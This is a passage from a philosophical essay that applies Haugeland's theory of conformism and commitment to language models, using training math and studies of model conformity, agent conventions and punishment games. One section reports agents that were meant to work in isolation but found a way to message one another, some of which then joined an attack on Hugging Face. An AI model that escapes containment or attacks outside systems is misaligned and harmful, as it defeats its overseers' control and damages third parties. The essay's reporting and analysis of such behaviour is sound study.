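| People fall ill from a well that passed the test | Calls the well clean as long as her neighbors do | Repeats the test as she learned it, with a clear conscience | Looks for the cause, and changes the test if it is at fault |
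| Reaching the well takes half a day in the snow | Stays at home if her neighbors would | Goes if the guilt of staying would be worse than the walk | Goes, or openly records that she hasn't tested the well |

The first case separates the plain conformist from the others, though only over time. Haugeland's creatures don't calculate, so a conformist doesn't start cheating as soon as her neighbors look away. She keeps her habits when they aren't there, but nothing corrects her when she slips.

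The first case doesn't separate internalized censure from commitment, because a hidden observer would see the woman fill the same jars either way. *Heidegger, Care, and Reason* makes a similar point about building a birdhouse. A carpenter and an artist could go through the same motions, but they would judge their success differently because each would be trying to be something different.

A change in the community's attitude is a better test, but it can take years to work. Emigrants sometimes keep up customs that their home village dropped long ago, and they may do so only out of guilt. Commitment differs from conformity in what would change the tester's mind. If she has internalized censure, new neighbors who frown at her jars for long enough may make her ashamed of testing. If she is committed, their frowns might make her unhappy, but only something about the water would persuade her that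 she could stop.

Willingness to make sacrifices is a less reliable test of commitment than it may seem. Guilt and shame can be strong enough to make people risk their lives, so a dangerous walk to the hill well doesn't prove that the tester is committed. A committed tester might also stay home to look after a sick child, but she would then leave the entry for the well blank rather than write "clean" or decide that the well had never really counted.

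The illness is the most informative case. The conforming tester feels guilty only about departing from the method she learned, so if she followed it, she can watch people fall ill without feeling that she has done anything wrong. A committed tester who also followed the method would still need to find out what went wrong, because she was trying to learn whether the water was clean.

But a community can also censure people for ignoring evidence. If the tester's elders scolded her whenever she shrugged off an unexplained illness, she will feel guilty about shrugging one off now and will investigate just as a committed tester would. This gives some support to the 1982 view that commitment grows out of conformism. We could then distinguish commitment from conformity only if her neighbors stopped asking why people fall ill and she went on asking, at some sacrifice and with nobody watching. If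 she is still carrying jars up the hill after ten years of this, guilt is a less likely explanation than it was in the first winter.

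## Does training on human data reproduce conformist norms?

Haugeland's creatures acquire norms by copying their neighbors, who bite them when they deviate. Developers train a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first to fit a vast amount of human writing and then according to ratings of its own answers. This looks much like imitation followed by censure, so we might expect the finished model to resemble a conformist. How closely it does depends on what each stage of training rewards.

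### How developers train a language model

Developers call the first stage *pretraining*. The model goes through text and predicts each word from the words before it. (Strictly speaking, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Its prediction is a set of probabilities for what might come next, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside the model, its *weights*, to reduce a penalty:

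penalty = −log(the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

Suppose the text contains thousands of scenes in which two villagers meet on a road, and the greeting is "hello" in 80 percent of them and "morning" in the rest. If the model gives "hello" a probability of 0.80, its average penalty is 0.50, using natural logarithms. If it gives "hello" 0.95, the penalty is slightly lower in the "hello" scenes but much higher in the others, and the average rises to 0.64. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. In the terms of Henrich and Boyd's model, pretraining therefore produces a plain copier, which reproduces behaviors at the frequencies it finds them, without favoring the majority.

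A pretrained model continues a text the way similar texts usually continue. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write four more questions, as if the first came from an exam paper. In the procedure that Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022, people write good answers for the model to imitate, and then raters compare different answers to the same request. Developers use the comparisons to train a second program, a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score. They fit the scores so that

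P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An answer with a two-point lead, for example, should win about 88 percent of the time. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its earlier probabilities, because otherwise it tends to drift toward strange texts that the reward model scores too highly.

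A language model can supply the ratings instead of people. In *constitutional AI*, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model compares answers using a short list of written principles. It applies these principles with abilities it acquired from human text, so it doesn't need a second list for applying the first, and the regress that defeated regulism doesn't arise.

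### What the comparison with conformism leaves out

In Haugeland's account, norms form because creatures change one another's dispositions. Pretraining changes the model but not the text it learns from, so the model resembles a youngster whose elders have stopped learning. The influence is less one-sided than it used to be, because people now publish a great deal of text written by language models, and some of it ends up in the training data of later models.

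Written text also differs from a neighbor's behavior. People seldom write down that someone said hello, but they may well write about someone who didn't, so what is common in writing may be rare in life. The text includes the words of thieves, saints and people scolding one another, and the model learns to continue all of them. A creature that gets bitten changes its behavior, but in pretraining a scolding is only another passage to predict, and a model can learn to write a convincing one without ever being scolded.

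Ratings resemble censure more closely, since a low score makes the model less likely to give similar answers. But Haugeland's creatures censure their neighbors for being different, while raters are supposed to mark answers down for being unhelpful, false or dangerous. An unusual answer can therefore score higher than an ordinary one that is wrong.

The model doesn't rate the raters, either. It is like a village dog that learns to stay out of the hut but never censures anyone else for going in. It resembles a unit of accountability in one narrow respect, because a low score for a single answer changes how every later copy of the model will behave. But developers usually fix the weights before they release a model. A user who scolds it may get an apology and better behavior for the rest of the conversation, but the next user meets the same dispositions as before. Users therefore can't hold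 such a model to anything over time. Raters also don't have to think that the model has done wrong, since they may just be choosing the better of two drafts.

Training could still produce something that behaves much like a conformist. A well-brought-up villager greets people the way others do, and she knows that her neighbors care how people greet each other but not whether they shop early. A language model might greet people in the usual way without knowing what anyone minds. Or it might know what people mind in the villages it has read about but be unable to work this out in a new one.

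### Do models favor typical answers?

Preference training may turn the plain copier into something closer to a conformist. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Jiayi Zhang and colleagues argue that raters have a *typicality bias*, a tendency to prefer text that sounds familiar even when it is no better. Suppose raters score each answer by its quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability after pretraining. Let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the earlier probabilities. Training then settles on new probabilities proportional to

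(earlier probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality/β)

If two answers are equally good, only the first factor matters. With α equal to β, the exponent is 2, so probabilities of 0.80 for "hello" and 0.20 for "morning" become roughly 0.94 and 0.06. As in conformist transmission, the larger share grows and an even split stays even. A slight preference for the familiar among raters is enough to cause this, even if they don't want conformity.

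In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar the answers of finished models are. They collected about 26,000 requests with no single right answer from real chatbot conversations, and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. A separate program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and they compared these lists to score the similarity of any two answers, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family, asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, produced the same one word for word.

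Jiang and colleagues compared these numbers with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two people answering the same question in English would probably score higher than that. They looked instead at pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, though much less than the first comparison suggested.

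Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. Of 750 answers from 15 recent models, 80.5 percent mentioned a river. In answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 other models, the figure was 90.2 percent. The remaining answers were spread over many rarer comparisons.

That is a strong preference for one answer, but people have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus. If four out of five people would also say "river", the models are matching human writing and preference training has added nothing. Neither team knows what people would say. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but didn't use the results because they suspected that a language model had written most of the participants' answers. Testing the same models before and after preference training would also help, since typicality bias should make the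 later answers more uniform.

Prompting can easily bring out the rarer answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers the researchers could classify, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. The models usually give a common answer but can give others when asked, unlike a conformist that had learned to greet at ten paces and would not switch to four at a stranger's request.

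Rival companies' models may give similar answers without influencing one another. Jiang and colleagues don't determine the cause, but they mention shared data and text written by other models as possibilities. Similarly, two villages may use the same greeting because one copied the other or because the same settlers founded both.

They also gathered 31,250 human judgments of answers, with 25 people judging each answer or pair of answers, and compared them with the scores that reward models gave. The scores followed the human averages less closely when people considered the answers about equally good or disagreed about them. Some of this is a statistical effect, because correlations shrink when the things being compared differ less. But if a reward model scores one of two equally welcome answers higher, training will make the other rarer, as if people had censured it, even though nobody objects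 to it.

### Do models know what people approve of?

A model that gives typical answers might still be unable to predict which behavior people approve of. In 2025 Pontus Strimling and colleagues tested this by comparing models' predictions with people's ratings of how appropriate a behavior was in each of 555 everyday scenarios. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, came closer to the average rating than any individual participant did. In a second study, three other models each came closer than at least about 96 percent of participants.

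The comparison somewhat favors the models, because a person who rates a behavior gives her own opinion, which may be unusual, while a model trained on many people's writing is well placed to produce an average. The models also made similar errors, so asking several of them would not remove the mistakes. Even so, models can apparently estimate quite accurately how people feel about behavior such as laughing at a funeral, without any direct experience of it.

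Ten years ago, AI researchers expected it to be much harder to teach machines everyday norms. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) discusses an example from 2016 about a cleaning robot that should throw away candy wrappers but keep a dropped cellphone. Researchers assumed that a designer would have to specify this common sense in the robot's goals. A language model already associates cellphones with owners, so someone can tell it to clean the way a janitor would.

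A model's knowledge of what people approve of is only as current as its training text. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) note that a model trained only on material from 1950 would have very different norms about authority and the roles of men and women. A model can also know what people approve of without being disposed to do it, just as a confidence trickster may understand his victims' manners better than they do and still cheat them.

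### Can models tell a norm from a habit?

If a group's norms are too new or too local to appear in the training text, a model has to learn them from the group. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested this with 48 arbitrary rules, so a model could not know from its training whether a particular group had adopted any of them. One rule required every message to contain a lightning-bolt symbol, another required messages to begin with the invented word "gramblix", and a third required "velmish" in place of the word "a".

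The group consisted of two copies of GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, which debated difficult multiple-choice questions. Both knew the rule and followed it. A newcomer, Google's Gemma-3 4B, joined them without knowing the rule. If the newcomer's message followed the rule, the others shared their reasoning, which improved its chance of answering correctly. If the message didn't, they replied "No response." The newcomer took part in fifty questions, each debated for three rounds. It mostly watched at first, then joined in more and more often.

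When the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates to go on, it almost never learned the rule, and its accuracy stayed below 30 percent. This approach also failed with Claude Sonnet, a much more capable Anthropic model. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a *normative module*, in which another model edits the newcomer's message before the group sees it. They tried four designs:

- *Direct Edit* receives transcripts of the others talking and makes the message consistent with them.
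- *Infer + Edit* first writes a sentence or two describing the rule, then edits the message to fit the description.
- *Contrastive* compares messages that received proper replies with messages that received none.
- *Theory of Mind* keeps running estimates of what each member believes the rule to be.

These modules helped a great deal, but unevenly. Direct Edit did best, following the rules about 61 percent of the time on average. Infer + Edit ranged from 6 to 63 percent, depending on which model did the editing. Inserting a symbol or fixed phrase was fairly easy, but using a word an exact number of times succeeded only 17 percent of the time. With one editing model, Direct Edit followed a rule to begin messages with "gramblix" 62 percent of the time, but followed the same rule for "zorbax" less than 2 percent of the time. Someone who had understood the rule would probably do about as well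 with either word. Wynn and colleagues suspect that the modules were picking up patterns the underlying model could already produce easily.

Next they gave the group's members personal habits that nobody enforced. In one group the rule was to include the lightning bolt, and the habits were a star symbol, the word "side" and the word "velmish". A Theory of Mind module inferred that every message must contain all four. It also made up purposes for them, such as lightning bolts marking paragraphs and stars marking secondary points in lists. In general, the better a module followed the real rule, the more of the habits it copied. The designs that took the group's refusals into account copied somewhat fewer habits, but still copied some.

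Finally, Wynn and colleagues tested the models in a setting where copying could hurt their performance. They limited messages to 200 words, told both the newcomer and the module about the limit, and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that copied the sonnet might have no room left for its answer. Accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply in nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest editing model, both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues infer that the models kept copying despite the drawbacks, whereas preschoolers copy useless actions selectively when copying has a drawback.

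The modules therefore failed to distinguish a norm from a mere regularity. They imitate, but they don't learn from the group's refusals which behavior to imitate.

The experiment doesn't show that language models in general can't learn this. It tested only one newcomer, a small model, and every debate used the same set of test questions. With only two members to watch, it is hard to tell one member's habit from a rule that both follow, especially if the habit involves a common word such as "side". The instructions also explain some of the failures. Direct Edit told the editing model to match the "communication patterns" in the transcripts, which include the habits, so the model was following instructions when it copied them. The newcomer that relied on memory was told to find constructive ways to restart a stalled discussion, but not that the group might have a rule, so it may never have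 looked for one. No people took part, so we don't know how well a person would do when the only sign of a mistake was "No response."

After getting a reply to a message with all four markers, a more resourceful newcomer could have sent four more messages, each leaving out a different marker. The group would have stayed silent only when the lightning bolt was missing. Wynn and colleagues similarly suggest that future systems should check whether the group would still have refused a message if a certain feature had been absent. A longer memory of what usually occurs together would not replace this test of cause and effect.

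### A theory of appropriateness

The two papers by Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, offer a theory of norms that covers both people and language models. The first opens with a question from Haugeland's 1982 paper, what it is to be a person, and uses his contrast between using words and taking part in a community. Leibo and colleagues think that language models now clearly use words. Whether they take part in communities is less clear, and depends partly on whether people accept their behavior as appropriate.

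The theory treats people as having something like a language model in the brain. On this view, they act by completing patterns, as if they were asking what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does here. Someone lowers his voice in a library because that is the most likely continuation for a person like him in a place like that, not because he has weighed the benefits of quiet.

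In the sequel, Leibo and colleagues define a *convention* as a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent. A villager's greeting depends on precedent in this sense if replacing all her memories of people saying hello with memories of people bowing would make her more likely to bow. A *sanction* is any word or act that conveys approval or disapproval. It works by giving people information and need not hurt anyone. If a woman tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave, even though the prime minister never hears the remark.

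They then call a behavior *normative* when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative, as long as the convention holds widely among strangers and not just within a family. The behavior itself can be rare, because only the sanctioning has to be conventional. Gilbert's thank-you notes can therefore be a norm even though people seldom write them.

Haugeland would recognize most of this, but he started with creatures that had no language, whereas Leibo and colleagues start with adults who have already absorbed a culture. They acknowledge that their approach explains less about where culture came from. Their theory therefore can't replace his account of the origin of norms, though it may better describe how norms work among people who talk.

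Leibo and colleagues apply this account to AI by rejecting the common view that *alignment* means making a system pursue the goals of the people it serves. People disagree about goals but still live together because they have ways of preventing and settling conflicts, including a shared sense of what is appropriate. A chatbot should likewise fit its setting. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be out of place from a customer-service assistant, and a program that helps write fantasy games can describe violence that would be inappropriate in a kindergarten. Leibo and colleagues compare the chatbot's task to moderating an online forum, except that the chatbot has to moderate itself.

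*Reading the Room* casts some doubt on how well models can do this. The sequel conjectures that newcomers to a population will adopt its norms by observing whom the others sanction. Wynn and colleagues' newcomers mostly didn't adopt the norms until an editor helped them, and then they also adopted the group's habits. Leibo and colleagues could answer that unspoken norms enter a person's weights slowly, through repetition, and that Wynn and colleagues never changed the newcomer's weights. But a person who moves to a village learns to greet people within a week or so, and a chatbot that had to wait for retraining would take much longer.

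The sequel also claims that the theory is simpler than its rivals. Economists have to assume that people maximize something and then specify what they want, while pattern completion is supposed to explain those wants as well. But Leibo and colleagues give each simulated person a network trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of people's wants. The assumptions seem to be in the training data instead, where they are harder to count.

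The most serious difficulty concerns truth. Leibo and colleagues extend their account to reasoning, and conclude that even what is rational is "ultimately controlled through sanctioning by members of the relevant community." In one of their own examples, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. If a community taught its children to say 10 and ridiculed anyone who said 5, then on this theory 10 cents would be the rational answer there. But a 10-cent ball and a bat costing a dollar more would still cost $1.20 together.

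This objection led Haugeland to abandon a communal standard for factual claims. Leibo and colleagues could reply that they are only describing what communities *count* as rational. That is a reasonable project, but a developer couldn't use the theory to decide whether a chatbot should give the approved answer or the right one. They also write that some communities, such as scientists, have norms of deferring to feedback from the physical world. This concedes the main point, because that feedback can contradict what everyone approves of, and a community that defers to it is using something other than its own sanctions to decide what is correct.

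A chatbot trained only to be appropriate would tell the people in this community that the ball costs 10 cents. In practice, developers also reward models for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as arithmetic.

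## Do language models conform to and censure one another?

A chatbot that answers one person at a time doesn't interact with other chatbots. But developers increasingly run language models as *agents*, which carry out tasks over many steps and often exchange messages with other agents. Such agents could copy and reproach one another as Haugeland's creatures do, and they might arrive at norms that no developer trained into them.

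An agent's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so another agent's message can affect its behavior only while some record of the message remains in the text it works from. Any norm among agents therefore has to persist in their records.

### Two reasons to follow a group

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished *informational* influence, in which people treat what others do as evidence, from *normative* influence, in which they want acceptance or fear disapproval. Suppose a visitor notices that everyone in a village crosses the river by the upper bridge. She may do the same because the villagers probably know something about the lower bridge, or because they would stare at her if she didn't.

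Deutsch and Gerard built on experiments by Solomon Asch. Each of Asch's participants sat in a group whose other members were secretly working for him, and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. People who judged alone almost never made a mistake. When the others all gave the same wrong answer, participants went along with it about a third of the time.

Deutsch and Gerard had some people judge the lines face to face and others in separate booths, where they answered by pressing buttons and thought nobody could identify them. People in the booths followed the wrong majority less often, so some of the face-to-face conformity probably came from normative influence. But they still made more mistakes than people who judged alone, presumably because they took the other answers as evidence about the lines.

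Haugeland's account requires something closer to normative influence, because a creature that copied its neighbors only to get information would have no reason to censure one that behaved differently.

### Voting on a piece of fruit

Most experiments on conformity in language models have used questions with right answers, where a model that follows the others may be sensibly treating their answers as evidence. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) looked for normative influence by using a question with no right answer. They told a model that it was at a meeting of twenty people who were voting on whether to display an apple or a banana in the room. Before it voted, they assigned it a private preference, say for the apple, and told it that the colleagues it had asked all preferred the banana.

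One version of the instructions described a named ballot, in which everyone would see how the model voted, and the other described a secret ballot. Bito and colleagues measured normative conformity as how much more often the model voted with its colleagues in the named ballot than in the secret one. For example, a model that voted with its colleagues 30 percent of the time in secret and 80 percent by name would score 50 points.

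They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5, and the versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They also varied other sentences in the instructions, each time comparing a sentence with its opposite.

| What the instructions added | Models that followed their colleagues more |
|---|---|
| The ballot is named, not secret | Four (all but GPT-5.1 and the small Llama) |
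| The vote will count in a performance review | Five (all but the small Llama) |
| The same colleagues will go on working together | Four (all but the two Llamas) |
| The colleagues have inspected the room's walls and lighting | Five (all but the small Llama) |

The last row tests informational influence, and the others test normative influence. The small Llama did not respond to either kind of influence. The large Llama already voted with its colleagues whenever the ballot was named, so the prospect of working with them again could not raise its score. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the named ballot but responded strongly to the performance review.

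In another test, the instructions included a record of earlier meetings in which other members had supported one speaker. Four models then became more likely to vote with that speaker. Some of this influence carried over to a stranger wearing a shirt of the same color in three models, but not in the other three. Bito and colleagues worry that a few malicious users could exploit this to steer a group of agents.

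They ran each version 120 times but set five of the six models to give their most probable answer almost every time, so the repetitions add little. Varying the question and its wording would have been more informative.

### What the votes reveal about motive

To find out whether the two kinds of influence differ inside a model, Bito and colleagues examined the large Llama. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. They recorded these numbers just before the model wrote its vote, and at each layer they subtracted the numbers for the secret ballot from those for the named one:

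change = (numbers with the named ballot) − (numbers with the secret ballot)

They did the same for colleagues who had or hadn't inspected the room. They compared the two changes using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The similarity was negative up to about the twenty-fifth layer and rose sharply in the last five layers, which Bito and colleagues attribute to the model preparing its answer. They cautiously suggest that the model may represent normative and informational conformity differently.

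But the two changes came from different pairs of sentences, one about who can see a vote and the other about walls and lighting. Early layers reflect the wording of a text, so the changes would probably differ there even if neither affected the vote. Bito and colleagues could check this by comparing two differently worded sentences about secret ballots. They could also add the change for the named ballot to the model's numbers while it reads about a secret one, and see whether its votes shift.

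The votes are also hard to interpret. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, people had their own impressions of the lines, and the booths let them report these without embarrassment. A model has no impression of the fruit beyond what its instructions assign it. Its nineteen colleagues exist only in the same instructions, so nobody can reproach it afterwards. It has also learned from human writing, in which people often give way when others are watching, and it may be continuing the scene as such writing usually does.

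To make this clearer, the instructions could add that the group looks down on people who change their minds to fit in. A model that responds to expected disapproval should then stick to the apple when the ballot is named, while one that merely associates public votes with agreement should still choose the banana. Even if the model stuck to the apple, that would show only that it takes account of likely disapproval, not that it minds being disapproved of.

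This may not matter much for the 1982 account, because Haugeland's creatures don't have motives in this sense either. Five of the six models were disposed to follow others to some degree, but the experiment included no other agents from which they could have acquired this disposition.

### How populations settle on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), published in *Science Advances* in 2025, studies groups of agents that interact with one another. Two agents at a time, drawn at random from a population of 24, play a game in which each chooses a name from a list of ten letters. If they choose the same letter, each gains 100 points, and if they don't, each loses 50. An agent can see what happened in its last five games, but its instructions don't mention that it belongs to a population.

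At first the agents rarely matched, but within about fifteen rounds all the agents in each population of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the same letter. The older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents also settled on a single letter. Imitation alone produced these shared patterns, without any agent aiming for one.

Haugeland thought that accidents could determine what a norm requires. In these populations, the outcome depended partly on a bias that was hard to detect beforehand. When Llama 3.1 agents could choose only Q or M, their first choices were split almost evenly. Their second choices were too, since they nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't. The bias appeared at the third choice. Agents that had played M and then Q, without a match either time, went back to M 85 percent of the time, while those with the opposite history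 went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. As the games continued, this asymmetry made the population more likely to settle on M. A developer who tested only a single agent's first choice would have found no preference.

Next, Ashery and colleagues took populations that had already agreed on one letter and added agents that always played the other, which they called a committed minority. With enough of these agents, the whole population switched. In one case 2 percent were enough, which is a single agent in a population of 48. Another case took 67 percent, which is no longer a minority. Some populations abandoned the weaker letter without any added agents. In an experiment with people that Damon Centola and colleagues published in 2018, the threshold was about 25 percent.

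Nothing in this design counts as censure. The game imposes the penalty, and the agent that keeps to the common letter loses as many points as the one that departs from it. A mismatch resembles a collision between drivers who keep to different sides of the road, except that neither agent gets angry at the other. The agents also tended to respond to a mismatch by adopting their partner's letter, whereas a creature that censured others would try to make its partner change.

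The agents have therefore arrived at something more like a convention in Lewis's sense, which people follow because each does better by matching the others. To test for a norm in Haugeland's sense, the experimenters could let agents give up some of their own points to take points from a partner that used the wrong letter. If the agents did this even to partners they would never meet again, they would be doing more than coordinating.

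### Paying to punish

Economists already use a game with this option. In a *public-goods game*, each player decides how much to contribute to a common pool, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play fifteen rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and its payoff from the pool was

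payoff = 20 − (its contribution) + 1.6 × (total contributions) / (number of players)

If all seven share a pool, each token contributed adds 1.6 tokens to the group's earnings but returns about 0.23 to the agent that contributed it. An agent therefore earns most by contributing nothing while the others contribute everything. Each agent ends up with 20 tokens if nobody contributes and 32 if everybody contributes everything.

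In each round, the agents could join a group with sanctions or one without. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens to keep or spend on sanctions. For one token, an agent could give another member one token as a reward or take away three as a punishment. The instructions explained the rules but did not encourage either.

In a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, people playing a similar game punished 1.66 times for every reward. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, with between 0.00 and 0.88 punishments per reward. Agents running on Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the people's 18.3, but gave about seventeen rewards for each punishment.

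Llama's agents seldom punished, perhaps because nearly all of them contributed generously. GPT-4o's agents practically never punished anyone, even though they gave fewer than 15 tokens almost half the time. There were more free riders among agents running on *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Agents running on one such model, o1-mini, contributed only 5.4 tokens on average, but they mostly joined the group without sanctions, where nobody could punish them.

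Rewards are also sanctions, but they require more resources as compliance spreads because there are more compliant neighbors to reward. Punishment in Henrich and Boyd's model, by contrast, requires few resources once nearly everyone complies. The agents in this game could keep giving rewards because they received new tokens for sanctions every round.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran these games in early 2025, and far more capable models have appeared since. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares a public-goods game with and without punishment. Punishment did not increase cooperation among models of any size tested, and agents that contributed more received more punishment. Agents also showed almost no tendency to retaliate. The correlation between punishment received in one round and given in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12.

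People in some societies also punish generous contributors, as Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues found in 2008. Haugeland's creatures might do the same, because they object to any unusual behavior, including unusual generosity. But they would also punish stingy members, and those they punished would start to act more like the others. A tendency to punish high contributors more than low ones doesn't fit this description, and it did not lead to more cooperation.

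### Warnings on Moltbook

In these games, the experimenters gave the agents a way to punish, but agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, can only write to one another. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) analyzed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents running on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act continuously with little supervision.

Manik and Wang classified posts and comments by keyword. They counted a post as an instruction if it contained words such as "run", "must" or "how to", and 18.4 percent of posts did. They counted a comment as norm enforcement if it contained expressions such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this". Such comments made up a larger share of replies to instructions than of replies to other posts. Most comments expressed neither approval nor a warning. Approving comments were more common than warnings, and insults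 were rare.

Manik and Wang describe this as selective social regulation, but their keywords can't be used to distinguish censure from agreement. If one agent posts that others should never run code from strangers, and another replies that doing so is unsafe, the reply would count as enforcement against the post even though it agrees with the post. Posts that tell readers to run something are also more likely to be about security, where words such as "risky" come up anyway.

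Even a real warning may be only advice. An agent that warns readers that a program will delete their files is giving information about the program, without necessarily disapproving of the agent that recommended it. Manik and Wang also had no data on whether anyone followed the instructions, and they did not track whether agents that received warnings behaved differently later. By Haugeland's standard, a warning helps maintain a norm only if it changes someone's dispositions.

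There was little opportunity for such changes. The data include only about one comment for every seven posts. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), another analysis of Moltbook, found that 4.1 percent of interactions were reciprocal and that half of the network's communities lasted less than two hours. Haugeland's creatures, by contrast, meet repeatedly, so a youngster that greets wrongly will face the same neighbors again.

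It is also unclear how much of the reproach is a response to other agents. *Agents in the Wild* found that 51.2 percent of comments were exact duplicates of templates, and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) also found that agents repeated such templates word for word. If many of the warnings are templates too, an agent may post one without responding to anything in particular. Neither paper separately measures how many warnings are templates.

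These figures measure copying within Moltbook, not copying from human writing. Human forums contain many warnings against running a stranger's code, and a model trained on them can produce similar warnings even if no norm has formed among agents. None of these studies measured how much of the reproach repeats human wording. A comparison with similar discussions among people would help, and *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of how Moltbook's agents talk about themselves, names the lack of one as its own most important gap. Manik and Wang treat all of the content as the work of agents, but *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that some of it may come from humans imitating agents and that one person may control several accounts.

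Agents reproaching one another for breaking a convention they had invented would be better evidence, since they could not have copied that convention from a human forum.

### Conventions that agents made for themselves

Something like this happened in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes the conventions that the agents developed. For example, one agent set up a mailbox for replies, and others copied it. Agents also announced "holds" to ask others to leave a shared resource alone.

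Some agents kept to the holds, and one looked up how long another had waited in a similar case before stepping in. Others ignored the holds. When somebody changed a resource despite a hold, the agent that had announced the hold called them reckless or malign in its private reasoning and planned to post a veto. Agents also pressed others to honor their commitments, and some apologized for raising false alarms.

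This resembles Haugeland's description more closely than anything on Moltbook, because the agents treated a breach of their own convention as a wrong and not just as a surprise. But METR selected these examples from an enormous record, so we can't tell from them how often agents reproached one another for a breach. The agents also shared a goal, and a broken hold could ruin their work, so Lewis's account could explain much of their annoyance. The words "hold" and "veto", like the apologies, come from human workplaces, even if the particular arrangements were new.

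METR also describes how some agents began signing their messages after one accidentally impersonated another. The practice wasn't strict, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. But a later set of agents found the message board and took up signing from the messages left there, even though many of the first agents had stopped running by then.

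## Could an AI system be committed rather than conforming?

An agent that signs its messages because others do may not be committed to anything. Haugeland thought no computer of his day could be committed, and he explained why in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), three years before he wrote about conformism: "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." Writing about reading and translating, he argued that nothing can understand a text unless something is at stake for it. He returned to this idea in his later work, where he called it existential commitment.

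### A rat up a trouser leg

Haugeland listed four ways in which understanding a sentence depends on more than its words. A chess move makes sense only in light of the moves before it. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet," the grammar allows "it" to mean the bathtub, so readers need common sense to see that it means the raincoat. Other passages depend on a whole situation. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on his essay, includes his story of Khoja, who sees the moon in a well and tries to fish it out with a hook. The hook snags on a rock and breaks loose, Khoja falls on his back, and he is proud to see the moon in the sky again. Readers have to work out for themselves that Khoja is mistaken.

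The fourth way concerns the reader. A friend of Haugeland's had a pet rat that followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened it and it ran up the leg of her jeans, so she had to lower them in public, "very sheepishly", to get it out. German has several words for "sheepish", some closer to "stupid" and others to "bashful". Haugeland argued that a translator could choose the right one only by seeing that the woman was embarrassed, which takes a sense of oneself that an awkward incident can damage. He concluded that only a being that cares who it is can really read.

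This has not held up as a prediction about translation. A current language model can choose the word for "bashful" and explain why, since its training text contains many descriptions of embarrassed people. According to the lecture notes, Haugeland's own test of whether a machine understands a text was whether it could answer the questions that competent people could answer from reading it. By that test, the models understand the story about the rat.

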